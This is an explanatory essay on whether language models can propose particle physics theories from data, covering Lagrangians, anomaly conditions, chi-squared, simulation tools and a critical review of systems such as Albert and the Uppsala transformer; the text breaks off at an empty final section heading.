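# Using language models to propose physical theories from data, and checking theories that humans cannot follow

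## The proposal and the physics it relies on

Particle physics studies the smallest known constituents of matter and the forces between them. Its accepted theory, the Standard Model, covers the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Physicists test it mainly by colliding particles at high energy and counting what comes out. So far people have written nearly all the theories that might extend or replace it. The proposal is that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, could do this instead by writing a mathematical theory that fits experimental results. In the most ambitious version, the theory could be correct even though no human can follow it.

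That version needs five claims to be true:

1. The data constrain the theory. Existing measurements rule out enough candidates that the survivors tell physicists something about nature.
2. A model can search the candidates. There are far too many to try one by one, so it has to find good ones while skipping almost all the rest.
3. The theory yields predictions, meaning that someone or something can calculate from it the result of a measurement that nobody has made yet.
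4. Experiments can judge those predictions. The measurement has to be feasible, and it has to come out differently if the theory is wrong.
5. Nobody needs to understand the theory for any of this to work.

Physicists already rely on the first four claims whenever one of them proposes a new particle and others look for it, but the fifth is unusual. Readers can easily treat evidence for one claim as support for another. For example, a system's good fit to old measurements is evidence that a model can search, but very little evidence that the measurements single out one theory.

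### Two meanings of "model"

A language model is a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) across a huge body of text, adjusting the parameters after each batch of predictions. They then usually train it further to answer questions, write code and operate other programs.

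Physicists also use "model" for a theory with adjustable numbers, called parameters. 4gravitons' *Models, Large Language and Otherwise* (2023) points out that collider data fix the parameters of the Standard Model much as text fixes those of a language model. The Standard Model has nineteen parameters (26, a reader of the blog adds, counting the masses and mixing of neutrinos), and a language model has billions. A theory with enough parameters can fit almost any data, so statisticians have tests that penalize a theory whose fit depends on extra parameters. A theory that fails these tests may match the data that set its parameters and still miss the next measurement. The surest check is a held-out test, which compares the theory with data that played no part in producing it.

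A token can be a symbol in an equation, so a network can learn to write theories in much the way it learns to write sentences. In *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data*, Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026) trained a small network called Albert from scratch only on such symbols. *The FERMIACC* (Agrawal, Craig and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that instead gives a general commercial language model physics programs to run.

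### Fields and Lagrangians

A field has a value at every point in space and time, like the air temperature in a room. In a quantum field theory, each kind of particle is a ripple in its own field. The ripples come in whole units, which is why detectors can count electrons and photons one at a time. Quantum field theory is the mathematical framework of the Standard Model and most proposed extensions to it.

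Physicists specify such a theory with an expression called a Lagrangian, which lists the fields and their interactions. The theorist first chooses a symmetry group, and this choice determines which force-carrying particles exist and how they act on one another. The Standard Model's group is SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1). SU(3) gives the strong force, and the other two together give the weak and electromagnetic forces. The theorist then adds the matter fields, with a rule for how each responds to the symmetry, and the interactions that the symmetry permits. The remaining inputs are numbers that set the masses and the interaction strengths.

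Here is a small extension. Suppose nature contains one more particle, S, with mass M and no charge of any kind. Two gluons (the carriers of the strong force, plentiful inside protons) can merge into an S, and an S can decay into two photons:

L = L(Standard Model) + ½(∂S)² − ½M²S² + a·S·G² + b·S·F²

The two terms with a half in front describe S moving freely. G² and F² are shorthand for the gluon field and the electromagnetic field, so *a* sets how readily gluons make an S, and *b* sets how readily an S turns into light. Anyone who has this line and values for M, *a* and *b* can work out what the theory predicts, even if they don't know why its author wrote it.

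Many Lagrangians that look valid are inconsistent. The best-known fault is a gauge anomaly, where quantum effects break the symmetry on which the theory depends. A theory with this fault can be rejected regardless of the data. One of the conditions for avoiding it involves hypercharge, a number related to electric charge. The sum of the cubed hypercharges of all left-handed matter particles, minus the same sum for the right-handed ones, must be zero. (Left- and right-handed refer, roughly, to which way a particle spins relative to its motion.) In one family of Standard Model particles, the quarks contribute −3/4, counting each of their three colours, and the electron and its neutrino contribute +3/4, so the theory would be inconsistent without the quarks. Conditions like this are useful for a search because a program can check them with arithmetic before anyone compares the theory with a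 measurement.

Theory space is the set of all candidates a given search could produce. Alexander and colleagues estimate that theirs has more than 10⁵⁰ members, even with tight limits on the symmetry group and at most ten sets of matter fields. One of the most comprehensive public databases of theories beyond the Standard Model holds a few hundred.

A Lagrangian is a stated theory, meaning that its author has written it out as equations or code that someone else can use. A network trained to predict collision results directly, with no equations, has at most an implicit theory, meaning whatever regularities its parameters have absorbed. The distinction matters for prediction. 4gravitons' *Generalizing a Black Box Theory* (2024) explains that physicists who carry the Standard Model into a new setting take its fields and particles and ask how other things could consist of them. People who try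 to generalise GPT typically look only at what its outputs cover. The fifth claim mostly concerns a third possibility, the opaque theory, which is a stated theory whose reasoning no human can follow, though its predictions may still be calculable.

### What the Standard Model leaves unexplained

The Standard Model does not include gravity. It has no suitable particle for dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from its gravitational pull, and it does not explain dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe. It also does not explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Physicists have to measure its parameters, such as the electron's mass, because the theory does not explain their values.

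Very little of this is collider data, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give a machine collider data. The mathematician Peter Woit made this point in the comments under his blog post *The End of (one type of) Physics* (2018), after a reader suggested training a giant network on collider and astronomical results. Woit replied that people had already searched for a theory that matches the data, and had found the Standard Model. Only a handful of borderline numbers remained, he said, and fitting complicated theories with many parameters to so few numbers had produced nothing of value.

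The objection still holds. Eight years later, Alexander and colleagues report no unambiguous signal of new physics from the high-energy searches at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful collider in operation. This doesn't rule out the proposal, because a search can also draw on very precise measurements, astronomy and consistency conditions like the hypercharge sum. But the data are far less informative than the petabytes stored at the LHC suggest, because most of them confirm what physicists already believe.

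### Observables, sigma and chi-squared

An observable is a quantity that a theory predicts and an experiment can measure, such as a particle's mass or the rate of a given kind of collision. Physicists give masses in units of energy, usually GeV (billions of electronvolts); a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV.

Counts of random events fluctuate. If the Standard Model predicts 100 events in one part of a histogram, repeated experiments would mostly give between 90 and 110, because the standard deviation of such a count is about its square root. Physicists write the standard deviation as the Greek letter sigma and use it to measure how far a count is from the prediction. A count of 130 would be 3 sigma above the prediction, which is called a 3 sigma excess. Chance produces an excess of at least 3 sigma about once in 740 tries. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery at 5 sigma, which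 chance reaches about once in 3.5 million tries.

Those odds apply to one spot that the physicist chose in advance. A big experiment looks at thousands of spots, and some will show 3-sigma bumps by chance. A "local" significance does not account for this. The standard example is the 750 GeV excess, a surplus of photon pairs seen early in the LHC's second run. ATLAS, one of the two general-purpose experiments there, put it at 3.6 sigma local, and CMS, the other, had a 2.6-sigma bump in nearly the same place. The excess was a fluctuation, but theorists wrote more than 500 papers proposing explanations for it, many of them involving particles similar to S above.

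To compare a theory with several measurements at once, physicists usually compute chi-squared:

χ² = Σ (prediction − measurement)² / σ²

The sum runs over the observables, and σ is the uncertainty of each measurement. For example, a preliminary 2002 combination of data from LEP, the LHC's predecessor, put the mass of the W boson, a carrier of the weak force, at 80.447 ± 0.042 GeV. A theory that predicts 80.405 GeV is one sigma off and adds 1 to chi-squared, while one that predicts 80.321 GeV is three sigma off and adds 9. For a sound theory, the total should be close to the number of observables minus the number of parameters that the fitter tuned. A chi-squared near zero therefore doesn't count in a theory's favor when its parameters outnumber the measurements. As Alexander and colleagues acknowledge, chi-squared alone is not enough to choose between theories that each have several free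 parameters when there is only one observable.

### From a Lagrangian to a histogram

A collider experiment records electrical signals in a detector, and physicists turn those into histograms. The experiment doesn't measure *a* or *b*, so to test the theory of S, someone has to work out what histogram the theory implies. A standard chain of programs does this, and the FERMIACC uses it too.

| Step | Usual program | What happens in the case of S |
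| --- | --- | --- |
| Lagrangian | None | The theorist writes the line above and picks trial values for M, *a* and *b* |
| Feynman rules | FeynRules | Each interaction term becomes a rule for which particles can meet, and how strongly: two gluons with an S, or an S with two photons |
| Collision probabilities | MadGraph | The program joins the rules into diagrams for the process (two gluons make an S, which makes two photons) and calculates how often it happens |
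| Simulated events | MadGraph, then Pythia | MadGraph draws random collisions with those probabilities. Pythia adds extra radiation and the sprays of ordinary particles that quarks and gluons turn into |
| Simulated detector | Delphes | The program blurs the photon energies and loses some photons altogether, as a real detector would |
| Event selection | MadAnalysis | Only events that pass the experimenters' own cuts survive, for instance those with two energetic photons |
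| Comparison | MadAnalysis or separate statistics code | The surviving events, added to the expected background, go next to the measured histogram |

The expected number of events is the cross-section (the collision probability, which physicists express as an area) times the amount of data, times the fraction of events that the detector records and the selection cuts keep. The ATLAS photon search had 3.2 inverse femtobarns of data. If the cross-section for producing an S that decays to two photons were 5 femtobarns, and half the events survived, ATLAS should have seen 8 extra photon pairs with masses near M. Raising *a* produces more S particles, but a larger fraction of them decay back into gluons, so the photon signal doesn't simply grow with *a*.

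None of these steps requires anyone to understand why the Lagrangian looks the way it does. FeynRules will process a theory in the right format whether a person wrote it for deep reasons or a random generator produced it. So in a limited sense the fifth claim describes ordinary practice. But a theory in some new kind of mathematics, with no Lagrangian, would have no such chain of programs, and someone or something would have to build one before the theory could yield predictions. The existing chain is also approximate, because Delphes is a fast stand-in for the detailed simulations that the experimental collaborations run themselves. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that tools like theirs may ultimately work best inside those collaborations.

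A second route is to calculate quantities that have been measured precisely. A particle too heavy for a collider to produce can still shift these quantities slightly through loop corrections, in which particles appear and vanish in the middle of a process. LEP gave physicists indirect evidence of the top quark in this way, though it never had the energy to make one, before a collider near Chicago produced it in 1995. The usual programs for these calculations are SARAH, which derives the formulas from a Lagrangian, and SPheno, which evaluates them. The output includes the W mass, particle decay rates and several other numbers that LEP measured very accurately. SARAH is designed for renormalizable theories, roughly those whose infinities a finite set of parameters can absorb. The S theory as written above isn't renormalizable, so its author would have to add heavy charged particles whose loops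 generate *a* and *b*.

As of March 2026, according to Alexander and colleagues, no single automated chain combined the two routes to offer both loop-level precision and full collision simulation for arbitrary renormalizable theories. SARAH and SPheno connect poorly to the event generators. FeynRules and MadGraph simulate collisions well but, for a general new theory, stop at the leading approximation, without loops. An add-on supplies some of the missing terms, but its electromagnetic part is not reliable enough for sub-percent comparisons. This gap affects how well a model can search the candidates, because the search depends on the quality of the score. A system that scores theories only on the W mass can give a high score to one that a direct search at the LHC has already excluded, because the score doesn't include that result.

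### Where the idea came from

Stephen Hawking raised the prospect of computers doing theoretical physics in April 1980, in an inaugural lecture at Cambridge titled "Is the end in sight for theoretical physics?" Hawking asked whether physicists might have a complete theory by 2000, and *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics* (Johnston, 2018) sums up his answer as "maybe". In the version reprinted in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* (1994), he ends by saying that computers still needed human direction but, at their recent rate of development, might "take over altogether in theoretical physics". He also warned that even with a complete theory, physicists could make detailed predictions only in the simplest situations. They already had the equation behind all of chemistry but could solve it exactly only for hydrogen.

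John Horgan, a science journalist who had written about "machine science" in the 1990s, quoted the ending in a comment on Woit's post and added, "That was a joke in 1980, and it's still a joke."

The same post contains something close to the full proposal, from the astronomer Martin Rees. He imagined an AI that learns a particular version of string theory (a candidate theory of all forces, including gravity) and calculates consequences too hard for any human mathematician. Rees thought physicists would probably accept the result if the numbers matched the measured constants of nature, but he found the case less clear-cut than the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, where people could at least inspect the program. Woit replied that string theory has no agreed equations for a machine to solve. He also doubted that the fifth claim would ever come up, because an AI clever enough to find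 the final theory should be clever enough to write a textbook about it.

Overbye (2020) asked leading physicists about the idea for a *New York Times* article, *Can a Computer Devise a Theory of Everything?* Max Tegmark and a student had generated data from 100 textbook equations and built a program that recovered all of them. Tegmark conceded that no such program could yet find the deep principles behind the formulas, such as relativity. Jesse Thaler, who directs a US institute for AI and fundamental physics, hoped that within five to ten years a machine could be given the data and return an equation to replace the Standard Model. Thaler said the main obstacle is that nobody has defined success exactly for physical laws, as games do, which is why AI does well at games.

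Overbye's interviewees split over whether humans would understand the result. Steven Weinberg suspected that people too limited to grasp the final theory would also be too limited to design a computer that could find it. That inference looks shaky, because AlphaGo's programmers built a program that plays Go far better than they do. Nima Arkani-Hamed argued more convincingly that the laws of nature have come to rest on fewer and simpler, though more abstract, ideas over the centuries, and that undergraduates now learn in four years what Newton never knew. But that record includes only laws that humans managed to find. Michael Turner didn't mind if a theory came from the "local drunk", so long as physicists tested it hard before relying on it.

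In CERN Courier's *Stealing theorists' lunch* (2021), the theorist John Ellis suggested a workable division of labour in which physicists specify which particles and interactions are allowed, and an AI then looks for a combination that solves the open puzzles. Ellis expected the creative part to come afterwards, in devising new experiments to test the answer. Anima Anandkumar, an AI researcher, worried that a standard neural network would do badly because it extrapolates poorly beyond its training data.

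The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz made the strongest early statement of the fifth claim. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, argued from the growth of language models that machines may come to use concepts more powerful than symmetry, and that humans may never understand them. Physics World reported that Schwartz later told an audience that a theory of everything may be to people what chess is to cats. An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *A parable of explainability*, argues similarly: nothing requires physics to be easy for a human mind, so perhaps people should accept very complex models in place of explanations. These are conjectures. Schwartz's main evidence was a result about classifying particles, not about theories of nature: networks identify top quarks in simulated data better than any handful of quantities that physicists can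 extract from them.

At a 2024 meeting, Eliel Camargo-Molina and Yong Sheng Koay of Uppsala University presented a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that they had trained from scratch on Lagrangians. Their stated goal, in *Generating Lagrangians for Particle Theories*, was an AI system that formulates explanations for experimental observations. They hoped only for some initial pattern recognition from the network they had trained.

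In October 2026 more than 80 particle theorists at US universities and national laboratories, including Thaler, set out the idea in a policy document, *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett et al., 2026). It separates two activities that earlier discussions had often mixed. "Theory building" means starting from principles, constructing a theory, and calculating whether it reproduces known results. "Theory discovery" means starting from large datasets and inferring what theory could have produced them. The document calls theory discovery a form of inverse problem, which means reasoning backwards from effects to causes. The chain from Lagrangian to histogram runs forwards, and no program runs it in reverse. If two Lagrangians give the same histogram, physicists cannot tell from the histogram which one produced it.

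The white paper argues for shared computing and organisation under the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science, so its passages on discovery describe hopes more than results. Fleming and colleagues are also more cautious than Schwartz was, because they do not propose giving up human comprehension. They expect that large networks trained on physics data will "encode, in some fashion, a theory", and they want researchers to extract descriptions from those networks that humans can comprehend. Today's systems that propose Lagrangians approach the inverse problem indirectly. They guess a theory, run the forward chain and compare the outcome with the data. Albert repeats this cycle hundreds of times.

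## Searching for theories written in a formal language

Albert and the Uppsala transformer that Camargo-Molina and Koay previewed in 2024 both write theories one token at a time. The Uppsala network has a much easier task, so its successes and failures are easier to interpret. It reads a list of particles and writes the corresponding Lagrangian. *Generating particle physics Lagrangians with transformers* (Koay, Enberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full.

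### From a list of particles to a Lagrangian

This task has a right answer because, once a theorist has picked the symmetry group and the matter fields, the Lagrangian has to contain every term that the symmetries permit and no others, with at most four matter fields per term. For example, the term that gives the up quark its mass joins the left-handed quark doublet (a pair of particles that the weak force can turn into each other), the Higgs field and the right-handed up quark. With the signs that the fields have in this term, their hypercharges add up to −1/6 − 1/2 + 2/3 = 0, so the symmetry permits it. If the theorist replaces the right-handed up quark with the right-handed electron, whose hypercharge is −1, the sum is no longer zero and the Lagrangian can't include the term.

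Koay and colleagues use a vocabulary of 39 tokens. They describe each field by listing its properties instead of giving it its own token, so a user can describe a particle that was never in the training data. The Higgs field is written as FIELD, SPIN, 0, SU2, 2, U1, 1, which means a field with spin 0 that belongs to a weak doublet and has hypercharge 1. The Uppsala convention doubles the hypercharges used above. There is no SU3 entry because the Higgs doesn't interact through the strong force. In the output, numbered labels show which fields in a term are connected to each other.

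The group used an existing program, AutoEFT, and its own code to generate training data of about 280,000 Lagrangians for random, mostly short lists of one to six fields. It also added extra examples with three-field terms, which are rare in random lists but include the terms that couple the Higgs to matter. On about 64,000 Lagrangians that were not in its training data, the network got 92% exactly right, with the terms allowed in any order.

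The network did worse on the Standard Model. With only one family of particles, that theory has six matter fields and six Yukawa terms, which join a scalar such as the Higgs to two matter particles. The network tended to leave out four of the Yukawa terms. Koay and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which few Lagrangians had more than one or two Yukawa terms, and think extra examples would fix it. The answer also sometimes changed when they listed the same particles in a different order, even though the order has no physical meaning.

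When a list had ten fields, more than any in the training data, over 99% of the outputs still looked like sensible Lagrangians, but the hypercharges balanced in only 87% of them, and many terms were missing. The network miscounted the fields and mixed up their properties.

There is some evidence that the network learned more than surface patterns. Koay and colleagues found that, in the network's internal representations, the step from a field to its antiparticle tends to run along the same axis, whichever field they start from. This is weak evidence, because they first reduced the representations from 1,024 dimensions to three with a method that doesn't preserve directions.

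An anonymous referee of Koay and colleagues' paper for *SciPost Physics* raised a more basic limitation in August 2025, that the method takes no direct input from experimental data. It also can't go beyond AutoEFT, which already does the same task without errors. The group says that perfect accuracy was not the main goal. But somebody still has to supply the list of particles, which is unknown in a search for new physics.

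### Albert's grammar

Alexander and colleagues leave part of that list to the network. They write each theory as a sequence of blocks in a fixed order, using a vocabulary of 211 tokens. The first block gives the symmetry group, and the second describes how the symmetry breaks. The next block lists particles, and another sorts them into multiplets (sets of fields that a symmetry mixes, such as doublets). The interactions follow, each with a token for its strength. Masses and couplings are limited to coarse values, each 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten.

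The Uppsala network can produce a term that makes no sense. Albert can't, because a separate program checks each token before the network picks it. The network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score L. The program then adds a mask M, which is zero for tokens that the grammar permits at that point and minus infinity for all others. The probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(L(i)/T + M(i)) / Σ exp(L(j)/T + M(j))

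where T, the temperature, sets how often the network picks something other than its favourite. Suppose the next token has to state how a field responds to the strong force. The grammar permits three answers, called singlet, fundamental and adjoint. Say the network scores them 2, 1 and 0, but gives 3 to a token for hypercharge −1/2, which doesn't belong there. At T = 1 and without a mask, the network would choose the misplaced token 64% of the time. With the mask its probability is exactly zero, and the three legal tokens get 67%, 24% and 9%.

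Alexander and colleagues call the result hallucination-free, which is true in the sense that every output is a well-formed Lagrangian. But a well-formed theory can still have a gauge anomaly or be false.

The network is small, with 25 million parameters compared with the Uppsala network's 357 million. For pretraining, a program generated 100,000 theories by choosing at random among the tokens the grammar allowed at each step. The network learned to predict the next token in these theories. It reached a perplexity of 1.75, so its uncertainty was about the same as in a choice between 1.75 equally likely tokens. Pretraining used no experimental data or physics literature.

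### Two rounds of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a network's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Albert uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares theories within a batch. The program subtracts the batch's average score from each theory's score and divides by the standard deviation to get the theory's advantage. If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, a theory that scores 5 has an advantage of +2, and the next update makes its tokens more likely. Theories that score below the average become less likely. Training also caps the size of each update and penalizes drift from the pretrained network, to preserve what the network has already learned.

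| Test | What the program looks for | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gauge anomaly | Sums such as the cubed hypercharges; A is the size of the total mismatch | −ln(1 + A), plus a bonus of 5 if A is zero |
| Unitarity | A scalar coupling λ above 1, where the usual approximations stop working | −ln λ |
| Exotic particles | A new charged or coloured particle with mass m below about 100 GeV, which LEP should have seen | log₁₀(m / 100 GeV) |
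| W mass | The distance s, in sigma, between the predicted and measured W mass | 10 / (1 + exp(s − 1)) |

The first round used only the first three tests, with 64 theories in a batch. Within 15 batches, more than 95% of the theories passed. A network trained like this can easily end up repeating one safe answer, so Alexander and colleagues added a penalty for similarity. For each pair of theories in a batch, a program measures similarity by dividing the number of ingredients they share by the number that appear in either.

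The second round added the W mass and used batches of 32 theories. For each theory that passed the consistency tests, Albert's software wrote an input file for SARAH, and SPheno then calculated the W mass. An optimiser spent up to a minute trying at most 1,000 settings of the theory's free parameters and kept the setting with the lowest chi-squared. The scoring rule in the table gives 7.3 points for a perfect match, 5 for a one-sigma miss and 1.2 for a three-sigma miss.

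Alexander and colleagues tested Albert on a historical problem. They gave it the Standard Model's symmetry group and the mass, electric charge and colour of each particle known before 1990. This left out the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson. The only measurement was LEP's W mass of 80.447 ± 0.042 GeV.

The 320 candidates, in ten batches of 32, included six structurally distinct theories. All six contained a quark doublet with the properties of the left-handed top and bottom, a right-handed quark with the properties of the top, and a Yukawa term linking them to a Higgs field. The best theory had a chi-squared of about 0.13. Its fitted top mass was 178.9 ± 5.0 GeV and its Higgs mass was 146.9 ± 17.4 GeV. These masses are above the measured values of 172.5 and 125.2 GeV by 1.3 and 1.2 times Albert's quoted errors. The whole process took less than an hour on one GPU.

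### What the top quark does to the W boson

The W mass contains information about the top quark because of loop corrections. A W boson can turn briefly into a top and a bottom quark and back again. A Z boson, the other carrier of the weak force, can turn into a top and its antiparticle, or a bottom and its antiparticle. If the two quarks had equal masses, these loops would affect the W and the Z in step. The top is about 40 times heavier than the bottom, so they don't. The difference changes the strength of the force carried by the Z relative to the force carried by the W. At leading order, that ratio moves away from 1 by

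Δρ = 3·G_F·m_t² / (8√2·π²)

The factor of 3 is the number of quark colours. G_F = 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻² is the Fermi constant, which physicists get from the lifetime of the muon. For a top mass of 173 GeV, the numerator is 1.047 and the denominator is 111.7, so Δρ is about 0.0094.

To turn this into a shift of the W mass, physicists hold the Z mass, the Fermi constant and the electromagnetic coupling at their measured values. The fractional change in the W mass is then Δρ/2 times a factor of about 1.4, which depends on the ratio of the W and Z masses:

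80.4 GeV × ½ × 1.4 × 0.0094 ≈ 0.53 GeV

This shift is more than twelve times LEP's error of 0.042 GeV, so the measurement is very sensitive to the top mass. Because the shift grows with the square of the top mass, a 1% change in it (1.73 GeV) changes the shift by 2% (0.0106 GeV). The W mass therefore changes by about 0.006 GeV for each GeV of top mass, and an error of 0.042 GeV in the W mass corresponds to about 7 GeV in the top mass.

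That figure depends on already knowing the Higgs mass. The Higgs also contributes loops, but *Electroweak precision tests* (2025) explains that these corrections depend only on the logarithm of its mass. Doubling the Higgs mass lowers the W mass by roughly 0.04 GeV, and raising the top mass by about 7 GeV cancels the change. A 173 GeV top with a 125 GeV Higgs gives nearly the same W mass as a 180 GeV top with a 250 GeV Higgs, so measuring the W mass alone can only narrow the top and Higgs masses to a line of such pairs.

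### Where the error bars came from

Albert gave values for both masses, with an error on the top mass smaller than the 7 GeV that would remain if the Higgs mass were known exactly. Alexander and colleagues got these values and errors by running the optimiser 100 times on the best theory and taking the mean and standard deviation of the points where it stopped. The errors are not measurement uncertainties in the usual sense, because they depend on the optimiser's starting points, limits and stopping rule as well as on the data, and would be zero if the optimiser always stopped at the same point on the line.

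The paper describes these runs as covering the discretised parameters, but a top coupling of 0.5, 1 or 2 corresponds to a mass of about 87, 174 or 348 GeV. Those values can't give a mean of 178.9 GeV with a spread of 5.0 GeV, so the final runs presumably used finer steps.

Physicists made the same kind of inference before anyone had produced a top quark, with much larger errors. *Radiative Corrections in Precision Electroweak Physics* (2012) recounts that in 1994 a group combining electroweak measurements inferred a top mass of 177 ± 11 GeV, assuming a Higgs mass of 300 GeV. Assuming a Higgs mass of 1,000 GeV raised the result by 18 GeV, and assuming 65 GeV lowered it by 19 GeV. The group quoted these shifts as a second error. A later fit, in *Experimental Precision Tests for the Electroweak Standard Model* (2007), included the mass and width of the W boson and has nearly the same central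 value as Albert's but about twice the error. In the most recent comparison, *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (2026), Fischer, Haller and colleagues in the Gfitter group infer the top mass from all the other measurements, now including the Higgs mass.

| Estimate of the top mass | Input | Result (GeV) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 fit | Many electroweak measurements, Higgs mass assumed | 177 ± 11, then +18 or −19 for other Higgs masses |
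| *Experimental Precision Tests for the Electroweak Standard Model* | Many electroweak measurements, including the W | 179 (+12, −9) |
| Albert | One W mass | 178.9 ± 5.0 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Many electroweak measurements and the Higgs mass | 173.6 ± 1.5 |
| Direct measurement at the LHC | Top quarks | 172.5 ± 0.3 |

The Higgs mass makes the problem clearer. Just before the Higgs was discovered in 2012, physicists who already knew the top mass inferred a Higgs mass of 94 GeV, with errors of +29 and −24. In 2026, using a W mass five times more precise than Albert's, Fischer and colleagues still get 112 GeV, with errors of +19 and −17. Albert's error of ± 17.4 would mean that a single number from 2002 constrains the Higgs mass about as well as all the world's electroweak data today.

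The 2002 value was also too high. The current average that Fischer and colleagues use is 80.3625 ± 0.0077 GeV, and the Standard Model with the measured top and Higgs masses predicts 80.356 GeV. That prediction is 2.2 sigma below Albert's target and has a chi-squared of 4.7, much worse than the 0.13 of Albert's best theory. With the Higgs at 125 GeV, matching the target exactly would require a top mass of about 187 GeV. Albert's answer is therefore closer to the truth than a precise fit to its data should have been. This was probably luck, or happened because SPheno's calculation is less complete than the one Fischer and colleagues use.

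### How much Albert worked out for itself

All six theories contained a quark with the top's charge and colour, which is a stronger result than the masses. This result came more from the consistency conditions than from the data.

The argument fits in a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the left-handed bottom quark belongs to a doublet. The two members of a doublet differ by one unit of electric charge, so the bottom, with charge −1/3, needs a partner with charge +2/3. That is the left-handed top. One of the anomaly conditions requires equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed quarks. The doublet supplies two left-handed ones, and the right-handed bottom is only one, so exactly one right-handed quark is missing. Its hypercharge Y follows from the sum of cubes for this family:

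- the quark doublet: 6 × (1/6)³ = 1/36
- the right-handed bottom: −3 × (−1/3)³ = 1/9
- the tau and its neutrino: 3/4
- the missing quark: −3Y³

The first three add up to 8/9, so Y has to be 2/3, which is the right-handed top's hypercharge. This calculation doesn't use the W mass. A physicist could do it on paper, and theorists expected a top quark partly for this reason long before LEP started.

Anomaly cancellation would not require a top if neither the left-handed nor the right-handed bottom belonged to a doublet, because both would then have hypercharge −1/3 and their contributions would cancel. Alexander and colleagues say that anomaly cancellation excludes the Standard Model without a top, which is correct only if the bottom is in a doublet. If it is not, removing the top's loops would still lower the predicted W mass by about half a GeV, and some other new particle would have to make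 up the difference. So the W mass measurement contributed something to the choice of particles, though it couldn't have supplied the charge or the colour.

Albert also started with a lot of the answer. Its prompt contained the symmetry group, which took physicists many years to find. Its grammar permits only renormalizable quantum field theories and includes a block for symmetry breaking, the reason theorists introduced the Higgs field. One of the 211 tokens stands for the Standard Model Higgs field's value in empty space, although Alexander and colleagues write that they gave Albert no information about electroweak symmetry breaking. Physicists knew that value from the Fermi constant before 1990, so the token doesn't reveal the Higgs mass, but it does mean that the vocabulary already had a place for a Higgs field.

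They also report that the rewards favour simple theories, as an emergent form of Occam's razor. None of the four scores in the table includes a penalty for extra particles. An extra particle can make an anomaly sum nonzero or turn out too light, which would produce some pressure towards simplicity, but adding one that passes both tests does not lower the reward.

### Was the search better than guessing?

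The count of 320 candidates, from a theory space of more than 10⁵⁰, leaves out the first round of reinforcement learning, which could run to 100 batches of 64, or 6,400 theories. More importantly, nobody knows how many candidates a simpler method would have needed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) points out that Alexander and colleagues did not compare Albert with random or exhaustive search. If the prompt and the anomaly conditions leave few options, a program that generated random theories from the grammar and discarded the inconsistent ones might also have found the top quark.

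Other groups have made this comparison, and learned searches have usually done well. The survey describes an example from string theory, in which Constantin, Harvey and Lukas searched for versions of the theory with three families of matter. Their trained networks found promising candidates in nearly every attempt, within about 20 steps, while a billion random samples typically contained none. On a related problem, a network by Larfors and Schneider was up to 1,700 times more efficient than random exploration.

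*Searching for New Physics with Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Bouchard and London, 2026) is the closest comparison to Albert's task. Its transformer picks from a catalogue of 912 extra terms rather than proposing particles. Each term is built from known particles and describes an effect that a heavy unknown particle could have on precise measurements. The reward is the drop in chi-squared when the transformer adds a term to the theory. In their hardest test, Kumar and colleagues invented ten measurements that disagreed with the Standard Model by 3 to 5 sigma and mixed them with 22 others. The transformer found 21 sets of six terms that fitted acceptably. A random search with the same number of trials found none, and a genetic algorithm, which makes new candidates from the best old ones, found 16.

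Reinforcement learning clearly beat chance there but only slightly outperformed a much older method. The transformer's success makes it more plausible that Albert's method would help on a problem where the consistency conditions rule out fewer theories, but it doesn't prove that Albert searches well.

### The case for Albert, and richer data

A common objection is that a general language model was trained on thousands of papers about the top quark, so if it "discovers" one, nobody can tell whether the result came from those papers. Alexander and colleagues have a good answer, which is that Albert learned only from random theories and rewards. They call the result "genuine theoretical reasoning, not pattern matching against memorized literature". It is fair to say that Albert did not match memorized literature, but calling the result "genuine theoretical reasoning" credits the network with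 what came from the anomaly conditions, which people derived and wrote into the reward.

They also argue that no single constraint identifies the top quark, because the anomaly conditions fix its charge and colour while chi-squared selects its mass. This description of how the parts fit together is about right, and they accept that a single observable can't do much more than that.

To remedy this, the researchers look to more data from the FCC-ee, a proposed electron-positron collider that would measure about 100 electroweak, Higgs and flavour observables with errors below a percent, and in some cases below a tenth of a percent. Two theories that agree on the W mass would often disagree on some of the other observables. The researchers also want to add gravitational and cosmological observables, and the kind of interaction terms that Kumar and colleagues search.

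Albert could be given a harder test without a new collider. Fischer and colleagues list more than 20 existing electroweak measurements, and SPheno already calculates some of the relevant quantities. An obvious experiment is to repeat the top-quark search with all the LEP results available in 1994, compare the answer with the 177 GeV that physicists got, and run a random search alongside.

Speed could become a problem because calculating each theory's predictions can take from seconds to minutes, according to the survey, and a similar search by Wojcik, Eu and Everett went through about 1.6 million models. The survey suggests training a fast neural network to approximate the slow calculation and using the real programs only for promising candidates.

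In that search, Wojcik and colleagues rewarded theories that explained a discrepancy in the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and their network found many. An updated Standard Model calculation and a final measurement later removed the discrepancy. Kumar and colleagues face a similar risk with one of their examples, a search for terms that explain a high W mass. Their target of 80.411 GeV includes a measurement by CDF, an experiment at Fermilab. Fischer and colleagues leave that measurement out because it differs from all the others by almost 4 sigma.

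Without it, the Standard Model fits the electroweak data well, with a chi-squared of 13.8 for 17 degrees of freedom. If Albert trained on those measurements today, they would give it no sign of a missing particle like the top quark. The data could still rule out many of its proposals, but a theory with new particles could hardly score better than the Standard Model.

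## General language models that explain excesses in collider data

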